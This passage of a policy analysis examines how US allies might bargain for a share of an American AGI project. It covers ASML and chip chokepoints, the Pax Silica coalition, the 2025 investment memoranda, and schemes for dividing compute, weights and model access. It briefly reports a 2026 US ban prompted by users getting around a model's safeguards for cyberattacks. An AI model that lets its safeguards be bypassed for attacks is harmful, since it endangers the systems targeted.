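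The order of the supply chain creates another problem. Most of ASML's advanced machines go to factories in Asia, and the chips then go to American customers. The Netherlands could refuse to supply Intel's factories in Arizona, but it could hold back Nvidia's AI chips only by stopping deliveries to Taiwan. That would punish a third party, and the effect on American data centres would take a year or more to appear.

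ASML also depends on America for parts of its product. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* reports that ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and that an ASML subsidiary in San Diego builds the light source. The machines also contain American-designed chips. This dependence gives Washington practical leverage, and the US foreign direct product rule adds legal leverage by letting it control exports of goods made abroad with American technology or software.

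Suppliers also depend on their customers. Sim and colleagues think that losing a main market could ruin ASML, because it sells a few dozen of its most advanced machines a year to a handful of buyers and uses their data to improve the machines. Supplier countries also rely on the United States for defence and for access to the dollar-based financial system. guywj suggests in *The Limits of Leverage* that having ASML has left the Dutch "more pushed around, not less".

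Allies also compete with one another. Samsung wants TSMC's customers, and Japan's Nikon sells machines that compete with ASML's older ones. ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck* describes dependence on a single controlled supply chain as a strategic weakness for Japan, South Korea, the Emirates and India, and considers how like-minded countries could develop lithography together. If those countries did so, they would weaken ASML's position, which gives the Netherlands more bargaining power than any other American ally has.

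### Pressure in both directions, 2022 to 2024

Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that ASML gives Europe "great leverage" in the contest over chips. The talks between the US and Dutch governments about ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines to China are the best available test of that claim. DUV machines are an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, reconstructed the talks by interviewing former senior officials from both governments.

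The Dutch put some pressure on the United States. They had long complained that American equipment was helping Chinese factories manage without the EUV machines those factories could not buy. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment, at a cost to American companies such as Lam Research. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, said publicly that allies had asked America to have "skin in the game" and called the restrictions a down payment.

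The United States did not concede much by restricting its own companies. As Dylan points out, it would not have done so unless it had expected the restrictions to slow Chinese chipmaking. But American officials said they had acted partly to win Dutch support, and one described the restrictions as a "bet" that the Dutch would agree quickly.

American pressure on the Netherlands was more forceful. The two governments made an unpublished deal in January 2023, and in June the Dutch began to require licences for ASML's most advanced DUV machines. In October the United States applied its own licensing rules to some older ASML models, however little American content they had. The Dutch government regained the power to issue those licences itself in September 2024, but only by adopting the American limits.

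Former American officials told Dylan that they could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and partly because allies might have redesigned their products to avoid American parts. None of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. An ally that relies on this restraint depends on how the current president views alliances, and its monopoly gives it little additional protection.

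This evidence is limited because officials may prefer to remember their own side as the stronger one, and because the dispute was about selling machines to China. The Netherlands never threatened to withhold machines from America or its suppliers, so nobody knows how Washington would have reacted. Dylan's interviewees found such a threat hard to imagine, and one said it would require a willingness to accept risk that the Dutch had not shown.

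A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would further restrict DUV sales to China and the servicing of machines that Chinese factories already have. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 18 November that the Dutch government had called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. Eight days later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could end ASML's business in China, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). The bill's sponsors evidently regard servicing as a source of power over a customer. The Dutch would have the same power over factories that supply America,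 if they were ever willing to withhold servicing.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of governments that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI. The founding signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Qatar and the Emirates joined in January 2026. The Netherlands, Germany and the European Commission were among those that joined in June, and by August its declaration had 25 signatories. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, had only guest status when the group began, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

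The founding declaration requires very little of its members. In the text attached to the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025), the signatories encourage joint work on many technologies, including chips, energy and "frontier foundation models", the most capable AI systems. They also say they intend to strengthen cooperation on security and investment. No member has to supply a stated quantity of anything, and the declaration has no budget, voting rule or dispute procedure.

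Its only promise about access is that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The text does not define a trusted partner or say how much access one should get, so an ally could not use this promise to claim any computing time. NASA's promises about Gateway were also weak, but they did list the modules the agency meant to build.

The projects announced so far are mostly about trade and industry. At a summit in June, the State Department presented a system to speed up shipments through Panama, a training programme with Stanford University and an economic zone in Kazakhstan, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the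 Philippines have protested against a proposed technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. A country that contributes land may have to gain the support of the people who live on it.

American funding has been slow to arrive. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

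On 15 November, the seven founders, joined by India, Qatar and the Emirates, signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and infrastructure, undertook to protect them together, and proposed five working groups. The declaration also mentions mutually beneficial access to new technology. The Netherlands, which makes EUV machines, and Germany, which makes their mirrors, are not among the ten signatories and so have not accepted these commitments.

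Members' duties to protect technology are therefore becoming more specific, while their access is still only an aspiration. In *Pax Silica*, Cytera quotes Pablo Chavez, a policy researcher who sees "discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." Cytera argues that the group needs clear rules on who qualifies as a partner and what partners must do.

### The access ban of June 2026

Pax Silica's promise of access was soon tested. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited national security, after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and describes the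 order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

The order made no exception for allies. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had signed the Pax Silica declaration six months earlier, but their citizens lost access too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut the models down for all customers because it could not tell which users were American. A legal technology company sued the American government after its teams in Canada lost access to the models.

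The ban was still in force on 25 June, when the European Union signed the same declaration. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented signing as good for Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Asked about the ban that day, a State Department representative told The National that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition was based on this understanding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

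The interruption lasted less than three weeks and affected Americans too, so it is not evidence of a plan to deprive allies. The government may also have had good security reasons. But a hospital or ministry in Tokyo that relied on the models would have lost them without warning, and Japanese companies' contributions to the chip supply gave it no right to notice or an exemption.

### The case for bargaining together

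Allies acting together might do better than the Dutch did alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others collectively have enough capital, talent, technology and market size to bargain, although none can match the United States or China across the whole field. If the makers of lithography machines, memory and photoresist took a joint position, the United States would have several inputs to replace at once, and it would need some of them to replace the others. A new American memory factory, for example, would need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals.

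Dylan sets three conditions for leverage. The stronger country must be unable to replace the input easily, it must lose more from a cut-off than the weaker country does, and the weaker country must be able to withstand retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands clearly met only the first. A coalition would be better able to meet the third, since Washington would lose more by punishing five important allies at once, and members could compensate any ally it singled out.

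The second condition might change if AGI seemed close. A six-month delay in chip deliveries is ordinarily a commercial nuisance, but it could decide a race that both sides expected to end within two years. Forethought adds that allies who feared losing all their influence would take risks that look absurd today, such as threatening to supply China instead. It also thinks such threats might not need to be very credible if the allies asked for something modest. A guaranteed share of computing time would be much easier to grant than control of the project.

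So far, allies have mostly used their joint control of chips alongside the United States. Belfield wants them to go further and deny advanced chips to countries that host unsafe AI development. An ally could open bargaining over an AGI project by offering its cooperation in such a scheme as a contribution. The United States cannot carry out that policy well alone, so this offer may be the most realistic way for chipmaking countries to earn something in return.

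### Relocation, retaliation and stockpiles

A threat to cut supplies gives the United States a reason to move chip production home. TSMC's Arizona factory already makes advanced chips, and allied companies have promised much more investment in American plants. Each new plant reduces the supply that Taiwan or South Korea could withhold, though a factory in Arizona still needs Dutch servicing and Japanese materials. A country that wants to trade its position in the supply chain for rights in an AGI project should therefore expect better terms before the plants are running than after.

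Retaliation would be quick, as it was against Ontario. The United States could restrict allied chipmakers' access to American software and parts, raise tariffs, or bar allied companies from the American market. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan would worry most about losing American military protection. Taiwan has the most to withhold, but its threat to sell to China instead would be the least believable, because it depends most on American help against a Chinese attack. Washington could also offer a separate deal to the coalition member with the most to lose.

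A complete halt to chip deliveries to the United States would harm an AGI project by stopping the growth of its computing power. Chips already in American data centres would keep working for years, as would any finished model. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. A project that planned to grow at that rate but got no new chips would have a quarter of its planned computing power after one year and a sixteenth after two. That would be crippling in a long race, but it would hardly matter if the project needed only three more months.

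Buyers can also stockpile before restrictions begin. Before the Dutch controls on DUV machines took full effect, ASML shipped 21 of them to China in October 2023 and 16 in November, and China's share of ASML's sales doubled to 29% that year. American companies could stock up on Korean memory if they saw a dispute coming, though old memory loses value when the next generation of chips needs a faster kind.

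## Allied capital since 2025 in investment pledges and purchased equity

Governments can contribute money more easily than chips or researchers, which they do not own. In 2025 Japan, South Korea and the European Union announced a total of $1.5 trillion of investment in the United States, mainly in exchange for lower tariffs. The Japanese and South Korean agreements list AI among the industries the money should support, but neither gives the investor any computing time or a vote on AI development.

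### What each ally promised

On 4 September 2025 Japan and the United States signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* on strategic investments (2025), under which Japan will provide $550 billion. South Korea signed a similar one on 14 November, published in Korean as *대한민국 정부와 미합중국 정부 간의 전략적 투자에 관한 양해각서* (2025). It covers $200 billion in cash and $150 billion for American shipbuilding, which consists of investment by Korean companies, loan guarantees and ship financing.

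The Brussels Times' *EU - US joint statement* reports that the EU and the US expect European companies to invest $600 billion in strategic sectors by 2028. The figure is only a forecast, because the European Commission cannot order companies to invest in the United States. No one would be breaking a promise if the money never arrived.

| | Japan | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $550 billion | $350 billion | $600 billion |
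| Source | Mostly state-backed loans and guarantees | A state company for the cash, shipbuilders for the rest | Private companies |
| Who picks the projects | US president | US president for the cash part | The companies |
| Time limit | 19 January 2029 | Cash projects chosen by the same date, up to $20 billion paid per year | End of 2028 |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

The two memoranda say explicitly that they create no legally binding rights or obligations, and the German Marshall Fund (2025) notes that the European framework is not binding either. The EU has since put its tariff cuts into law, but not the investment.

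In Taiwan's deal of January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in projects they choose themselves, and Taiwan's government promised at least $250 billion in credit guarantees. A Taiwanese company building a chip plant in America can import chips free of certain tariffs, up to a multiple of the plant's planned capacity. This tariff exemption is a contribution-based right set by a formula, but it grants market access rather than AI.

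### Who chooses, pays and owns

Under the Japanese memorandum, the US commerce secretary chairs a committee that recommends projects after consulting a second committee with members from both countries. The president then chooses the projects. Japan has at least 45 business days, about nine weeks, to send the money in dollars to an account that the United States names.

South Korea negotiated slightly better terms. Its industry minister chairs the consultation committee, and South Korea pays in stages as a project reaches its milestones. Because it never has to pay more than $20 billion a year, paying the full $200 billion would take at least ten years. South Korea would therefore still have money to withhold after Trump leaves office, whereas Japan should have paid everything by then.

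The United States or its nominee manages the vehicles that hold the investments. In South Korea's case, it also owns each project company outright. Neither government owes the other a fiduciary duty, the legal duty that normally requires a fund manager to act in an investor's interests.

Japan and South Korea get some business for their companies. The American side should choose Japanese suppliers over comparable foreign ones where it can, though not over American ones. South Korea can nominate project managers. These preferences are weak. The Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026) notes that a De Beers subsidiary, not a Japanese firm, will lead one of Japan's first projects, a plant making industrial diamond grit.

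### One project's cash flow

The investment is more like a loan than a shareholding. The contributor is entitled to repayment with interest over up to 20 years, but only if the project earns enough.

Suppose South Korea pays $10 billion for a power plant that will last 20 years, at an agreed interest rate of 5%. Each year it is due a twentieth of its investment, or $0.5 billion, plus interest on the balance. In the first year the interest is also $0.5 billion, so South Korea is due $1 billion. Until it has received that amount, the United States gets a dollar for every dollar South Korea gets, so the plant must produce $2 billion of free cash flow (the money left after its expenses) for South Korea to receive its full $1 billion. The United States takes 90% of any free cash flow above $2 billion.

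| Free cash flow in the first year | South Korea gets | United States gets |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| $3.0 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.9 billion |

In the first case, South Korea's $0.4 billion shortfall carries over to later years. These figures exclude American taxes, which come out of the Korean portion.

If income is steady, South Korea would need about $0.8 billion a year to earn its 5%. The plant would have to make twice that, or about 15% of its cost each year, which is a demanding target for a power plant. *Korea's 1st US investment project stalled over unclear terms* (Nam, 2026) gives an expected return of about 5% for the first Korean project, a gas plant in Texas. If that is the return on the whole plant rather than on the Korean portion, South Korea would recover only about $8 billion of every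 $10 billion it put in.

The United States can profit from a project that loses money for its ally. The Korea Economic Institute warns that this gives the United States a reason to pick riskier projects, since it takes most of the gains without supplying the cash.

South Korea has some protection that Japan lacks. All its projects pay into one umbrella vehicle, which may let a profitable project make up for a weak one, while each Japanese investment has a separate vehicle. The United States also agrees to discuss a fairer split in good faith if it becomes reasonably clear that South Korea will not get what it is due within 20 years.

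### The price of refusing

After consulting the United States, either ally may decline to fund a project. If it does, it loses its claim to interest, apparently on its earlier investments too, until the United States has collected an extra amount equal to the sum the ally declined to provide.

Suppose the $10 billion plant produces $2 billion a year and South Korea turns down a second project costing $1 billion. In the first year, South Korea would get $0.6 billion from the plant instead of $1 billion, and the United States would keep the difference. In less than three years, South Korea would have lost the $1 billion it saved by declining, and it would have no claim on the second project. If its earlier projects earned little, the penalty would be smaller or take longer to add up.

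The president may also raise tariffs on the ally's goods to any rate he chooses. The day after Japan signed, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said tariffs on Japanese goods would go "back up" if Japan did not comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Japan Risks Tariffs Hike If It Shuns Trump Investment Picks* (2025). Korean influence over the choice of projects therefore "relies on the goodwill of the United States", according to the institute's *Continued Anticipation for Strategic Projects Under the U.S.-South Korea Investment MOU*.

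Bargaining over a project is less risky than refusing it. Nam reports that Washington raised its estimate for the Texas plant from $19.8 billion to $25 billion, and that Seoul objected that it had not seen enough evidence for the increase. On 30 September 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the project at $22.3 billion, close to halfway between the two figures.

### Tariff relief and the Supreme Court

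In exchange for the pledges, the United States set tariffs of 15% on most goods from all three allies. South Korean cars had faced 25%, so the importer of a $30,000 car now pays $4,500 in tariffs instead of $7,500. A separate clause on semiconductors in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) says the United States intends to give South Korean chips terms at least as good as those it offers any comparable chip exporter.

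These benefits are valuable, but the United States can withdraw them by raising tariffs again. CSIS's *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal* calls the resulting leverage over Japan "persistent", because the president can amend the tariff order whenever he decides that Japan has fallen short.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. The allies had offered their money partly to reduce those tariffs. They might have tried to reopen the deals, but other laws still allowed Trump to impose tariffs, and the duties on cars had never depended on the emergency law.

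In January, Trump threatened South Korea with 25% tariffs because its parliament had not yet passed the law needed to fund its US$350 billion investment pledge. Parliament passed the law in March, and in June the government launched a state company to manage the pledge, according to CNA's *South Korea launches company to manage US$350 billion US investment pledge* (2026).

The United States kept up its trade pressure after South Korea began investing. *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (Ko, 2026) reports that by October the United States had imposed a new 12.5% tariff on many South Korean goods over concerns about forced labour, and Trump was threatening to double tariffs unless South Korea joined a $54 billion gas project in Alaska. The new tariff was below the agreed 15%, so the United States had not clearly broken the deal, but South Korean officials feared that a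 second investigation would push the total above 15%.

The European deal nearly collapsed. EU governments gave final approval only on 25 June 2026, after the court ruling and Trump's threats over Greenland delayed it, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026).

### What the money had funded by late 2026

By early October 2026 South Korea had paid $2.4 billion, a little over 1% of its cash pledge. The money went to the Texas plant, which will supply AI data centres. American companies will run the plant, which should reach its full capacity of about 6.5 gigawatts in 2032.

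Japan had committed to far more. Its first two rounds of projects were worth $36 billion and $73 billion (Stan, 2026, *Japan says progress made on $550B pact*). About $106 billion of the total was for gas and nuclear power plants. In September, Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said AI and chips would carry very significant weight in the next round.

In October the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries announced two factories in New York state, with up to $21 billion of Japanese financing. That brought the announced projects, which may not all have been paid for, to about $130 billion, almost a quarter of Japan's pledge. GlobalFoundries makes older chips, not the advanced processors that train AI models. Trump said the US government would receive shares in the company, according to the Associated Press article *GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in New York* (2026). Under the memorandum,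 Japan can expect its repayments and a tenth of any surplus.

None of these projects gives Japan or South Korea a claim on an AI model, even when its electricity runs one. Europe's agreement may do slightly more for its access to AI. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its own computing centres. The purchase would not give it a share in anything, but the chips would be in Europe. *All the trade promises the EU and the US never meant to keep* (Gijs, Munster and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written a year after the deal, suggests by its title that Europe's record on its other promises may be poor.

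### How the governments defend the terms

Akazawa argued in July 2025 that Japan was not handing over $550 billion in cash. He said equity would make up only 1–2% of the total and loans and guarantees the rest, so conceding 90% of the profits would cost Japan little compared with the tariffs it avoided. This was a reasonable defence of the deal he described, but the memorandum he signed in September divides the proceeds of whatever Japan funds and has no separate rule for loans.

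The South Korean government emphasises its safeguards. Its industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said profit-sharing would not apply to the $150 billion for shipbuilding, according to Asia Business Daily's *Memorandum of Understanding on US-Korea Strategic Investment* (2025). Under a South Korean decree of June 2026, the returns the country expects from a cash project must cover both principal and interest, as Asia Business Daily's *USD 200 Billion Pipeline for U.S. Investment Opens* reports. The decree gives South Korean officials a legal reason to resist a bad project, but it does not bind the United States.

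The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called Europe's deal the most favourable the United States had given any partner and said the alternative was a trade war. Some outside analysts see benefits beyond avoiding harm. Chou, writing for the Hudson Institute, describes the Japanese memorandum as a powerful way to advance both countries' industrial and security interests.

These defences are fairly persuasive if the aim was to protect exports. But the deals mostly set an awkward precedent for an ally that wants a share in AGI, because the United States has obtained very large pledges without offering any AI in return and may see little reason to offer more next time.

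### Shares in American AI companies

An investor who buys shares owns property that American law protects. Japan received no shares for the investment it pledged in its September 2025 memorandum, although the pledge was larger than the value of OpenAI. A sale of employees' shares that October valued the company at $500 billion. Japan could not have bought OpenAI, because neither the owners nor the US government would have agreed.

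Foreign investors own parts of the leading American AI companies. The Japanese group SoftBank held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in xAI and Anthropic. The Gulf stakes are much closer to national ones because state-backed funds hold them, while SoftBank is a private company, so the Japanese government cannot count on its stake.

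A shareholder gets part of the profits and can sell its shares. If a fund owned 5% of an AI company that paid out $100 billion in a year, it would receive $5 billion before tax. That money could help a country whose own companies and workers were losing income to AI. But the fund's stake would fall to 2.5% if the company doubled its number of shares and the fund bought none of the new ones. By contrast, the space station partners' percentages did not fall when NASA spent more.

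Shares often bring little control. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its non-profit foundation has appointed the company's board, however much other investors own. Anthropic set up a trust, which has no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. Investors may have more influence if the company will need more of their money. In a memo that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf investors soft power over the company.

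Owning shares in an AI company does not entitle anyone to use its models or hold the weights. When the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, it made no exception for citizens of countries whose funds had invested. An investor can negotiate access in a separate contract. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with money and computing power for years, and under an October 2025 agreement it has rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032. An allied government could ask for similar terms, but American export controls could still override them.

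The US government also limits what foreign investors can buy. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal departments, can review even a small stake in a sensitive technology company if it gives the investor a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a role in important decisions. Stakes that carry more decision-making power are more likely to be reviewed. When the Emirati company G42 wanted to invest in the American AI chipmaker Cerebras, the review delayed Cerebras's stock market listing, and G42 settled for non-voting shares.

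Even complete ownership may not bring full control. Nippon Steel bought all of US Steel for about $14 billion in June 2025, but first had to give the US government a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants.

Finally, the government could take over an AI company. The US Constitution would require it to pay just compensation to both foreign and American shareholders. This would probably be based on the market price, but shareholders would lose their part of whatever the AI earned later. The government could also tax or regulate the company heavily without necessarily owing shareholders anything. South Korean investors can take the United States to international arbitration under the two countries' free trade agreement, but if the United States invokes the agreement's essential security exception, the tribunal must accept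 that it applies.

### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes making foreign shareholding the basis of AGI governance. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by the host government, with strengthened corporate governance. People and governments around the world would be encouraged to buy shares, and the host would lower security-related barriers to foreign ownership. Bostrom considers the model imperfect, but more inclusive than a national project and easier to set up quickly than a new international organisation.

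Wider ownership is already partly possible, since almost anyone can buy shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. It would give other countries some of the gains from AGI and perhaps less reason to obstruct the leading company. It would also give the United States a financial reason to want their investment before AGI arrived. That reason would weaken once the company was profitable enough to fund itself, and the foreign shareholders would then depend on American law and restraint.

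The model also favours countries that are already rich. Norway, with a sovereign wealth fund of about $2 trillion, could easily buy a large stake, but Bangladesh could not. A country that waited for clear evidence that AGI was close would probably pay more per share. Forethought's plan reduces rich countries' advantage by reserving a tenth of the equity for countries that follow the rules, so a poor country could receive some without buying it.

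## What an allied share of an AGI project could consist of

Shareholders in an AI company receive money, but a government that contributes to a joint AGI project could also ask for computing time, models, knowledge or jobs. The table applies the three tests for a share to seven possible benefits.

| Share | Can partners divide it? | Can a partner check it? | Can the lead state withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
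| Reserved computing time | Yes | Mostly | At once, if the chips are in the United States |
| Access to the strongest models | All can have it, given enough chips | Poorly | At once |
| A copy of the weights | All can have one | Yes, for the copy it holds | No, but the copy goes out of date |
| Research results | All can have them | Poorly | Future results only |
| Revenue | Yes | With an audit | Future payments only |
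| Places for staff | Yes | Yes | Within hours |
| Safety information | All can have it | Only by running its own tests | Future information only |

### Computing time, models and weights

Reserved computing time is the closest equivalent to crew time on the space station, and European countries already share a supercomputer this way. Half the time on LUMI, a machine in Finland, goes to the EU's joint supercomputing programme. The countries that helped pay for LUMI divide the other half according to their contributions. A partner in an AGI project could count the hours it received and run a standard speed test to check that the chips were as fast as promised. But it would need the operator's records to find out whether another partner was using more than its share.

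Access to a model is easier to share, because Japan's use of it takes nothing from Canada as long as there are enough chips for both. But a partner can't easily tell which model it is getting. Japan could test the model every week on a secret set of hard problems. A sudden drop in its scores would suggest that the project had substituted a weaker version. The project could also publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and use secure chips to confirm that Japanese and American requests go to the same file. Neither method would reveal a stronger model that the United States had kept secret.

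With a copy of the weights and enough chips, Japan could keep running the model during a dispute and adapt it to its own needs. The United States would lose control over what Japan did with the copy, which is a strong reason not to hand one over.

### Knowledge, money and jobs

Every member could be entitled to all of the project's research results, as under ITER's licences. Once a Japanese laboratory had learned a result, the United States could not take it back. But a few pages describing a better way to train AI could save a rival months of work, which is rarely true of results from a fusion reactor. The United States would therefore want to withhold the most valuable findings, and Japan might never learn that they existed.

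Revenue is simple to divide once the partners agree on what it includes. Suppose the project sells $100 billion of AI services in a year, and the US government uses another $100 billion worth without paying. A partner entitled to a tenth of the revenue would get $10 billion. If the agreement made the government pay the market price, the partner would get $20 billion.

Staff positions are easy to count, and people who work on a project learn things that never appear in its official reports. They might notice that colleagues are testing a model the partners have not heard about. But the lead state can shut allied staff out quickly. The American order of June 2026 that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Froman points out in *Myths, Fables,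 and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that some of those employees had created and maintained the models.

Safety information includes test results, accident reports and warnings about dangerous abilities. The United States would lose little by sharing most of it, though a report on how to get around a model's safeguards would also help an attacker. A partner that only reads reports has to trust whoever wrote them. A government with skilled testers would gain more from a right to examine each model before its release, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done by voluntary agreement with the leading companies.

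### One million chips divided like the space station

Suppose an AGI project has a cluster of one million identical chips. The space station's partners set aside the power and crew time needed for upkeep before dividing the rest. The project's partners likewise set aside 50,000 chips for upkeep, such as repairs and software testing, and another 150,000 for safety work. They divide the remaining 800,000 by the station's percentages, with the United States taking NASA's share. The last two columns of the table show the result if the project sets aside more than 200,000 chips.

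| Partner | Share | 200,000 set aside | 500,000 set aside | 700,000 set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.6% | 612,800 | 383,000 | 229,800 |
| Japan | 12.8% | 102,400 | 64,000 | 38,400 |
| Europe | 8.3% | 66,400 | 41,500 | 24,900 |
| Canada | 2.3% | 18,400 | 11,500 | 6,900 |

In the first case, Japan has a substantial resource. If one copy of the model needs 64 chips (an invented figure), Japan can run 1,600 copies at once and Canada can run 287. Each copy can serve many people, and neither country needs the others' permission for how it uses its copies.

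### What the percentages leave out

Training doesn't divide this way, because all the chips in a run work on the same set of weights and constantly combine their results. The run produces one model, and an eighth of its weights would be useless to Japan.

Japan could train its own model on its own chips, but it would have a sixth of the computing power available to the United States. If the computing power used to train leading models keeps doubling every six months, Japan would be more than 15 months behind, even if its researchers knew everything the Americans knew. Canada would be about two and a half years behind. If Japan, Europe and Canada pooled their 187,200 chips, they could reduce the gap to about ten months.

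The partners would probably do better to train one model together and divide only the chips that run it. But then they would need a separate promise of access to the finished model. Without it, Japan could receive all of its 102,400 chips and still have only last year's model to run on them. The agreement could require the project to offer partners each new model within, say, 30 days of the US government's first use of it. A deadline counted from the public release would be weaker, because the United States could delay the release.

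The definition of upkeep could matter more than any partner's percentage share. Suppose the United States decides that training the next model is necessary to keep the project going, and raises the set-aside from 200,000 chips to 700,000. Japan still gets 12.8% of the remaining chips, but its allotment falls from 102,400 to 38,400. The American allotment shrinks in proportion, but if the United States also directs the work on the reserved chips, the share of the cluster it controls rises from 81% to 93%.

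An auditor might struggle to object, because safety researchers also train and run models for weeks at a time, on the same chips as the researchers who make models more capable. A simpler protection would be to cap the set-aside at 200,000 chips and take anything above that from the American allotment. The United States could still reserve 700,000 chips, but it would have 112,800 left for itself, and Japan would keep its 102,400. Japan would also need a claim on each new type of chip. Otherwise the United States could move its own work to a faster cluster and leave its partners with the old one.

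### Allies' access to restricted models in 2026

No ally is known to have a reserved share of a leading American model. In 2026, allies' access depended on decisions by American companies and the White House, and it changed several times within six months.

Anthropic had limited an early version of its Mythos model to about 200 organisations because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the June order shut down later versions, some of these organisations kept the early one, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. Many close allies were already relying on Mythos for cybersecurity, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The European Commission objected that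 the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

The US government restored access to Mythos 5 for Americans first. In late June it allowed more than 100 "trusted" American organisations to use the model, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after a Commerce Department review. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) gives the official account.

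ENISA had to wait until September for access to Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that this was three months after selected partners received the model, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the talks took five months. By then, ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The end of the ban allowed Anthropic to supply the EU but did not entitle the EU to the model.

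An ally with a contract for a company's best model would still need the White House to agree. OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with officials. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). American law did not formally require companies to get approval for new models, though. HSF Kramer notes that an executive order set up a voluntary government review of up to 30 days and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

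In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes one official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, the second model in a month that it had not submitted to the institute.

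The White House dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. Conner writes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that this leaves it unclear whether the rules stop companies from sharing models with other foreign governments. Britain is one of the closest American allies and has one of the strongest government AI testing teams. If its access was this uncertain, most other allies should expect less access.

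The June ban may have been a response to an ally's access to the model. In one of three competing explanations Froman reports, Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other two are the discovery of a way around the model's safeguards and Anthropic's long dispute with the Pentagon.

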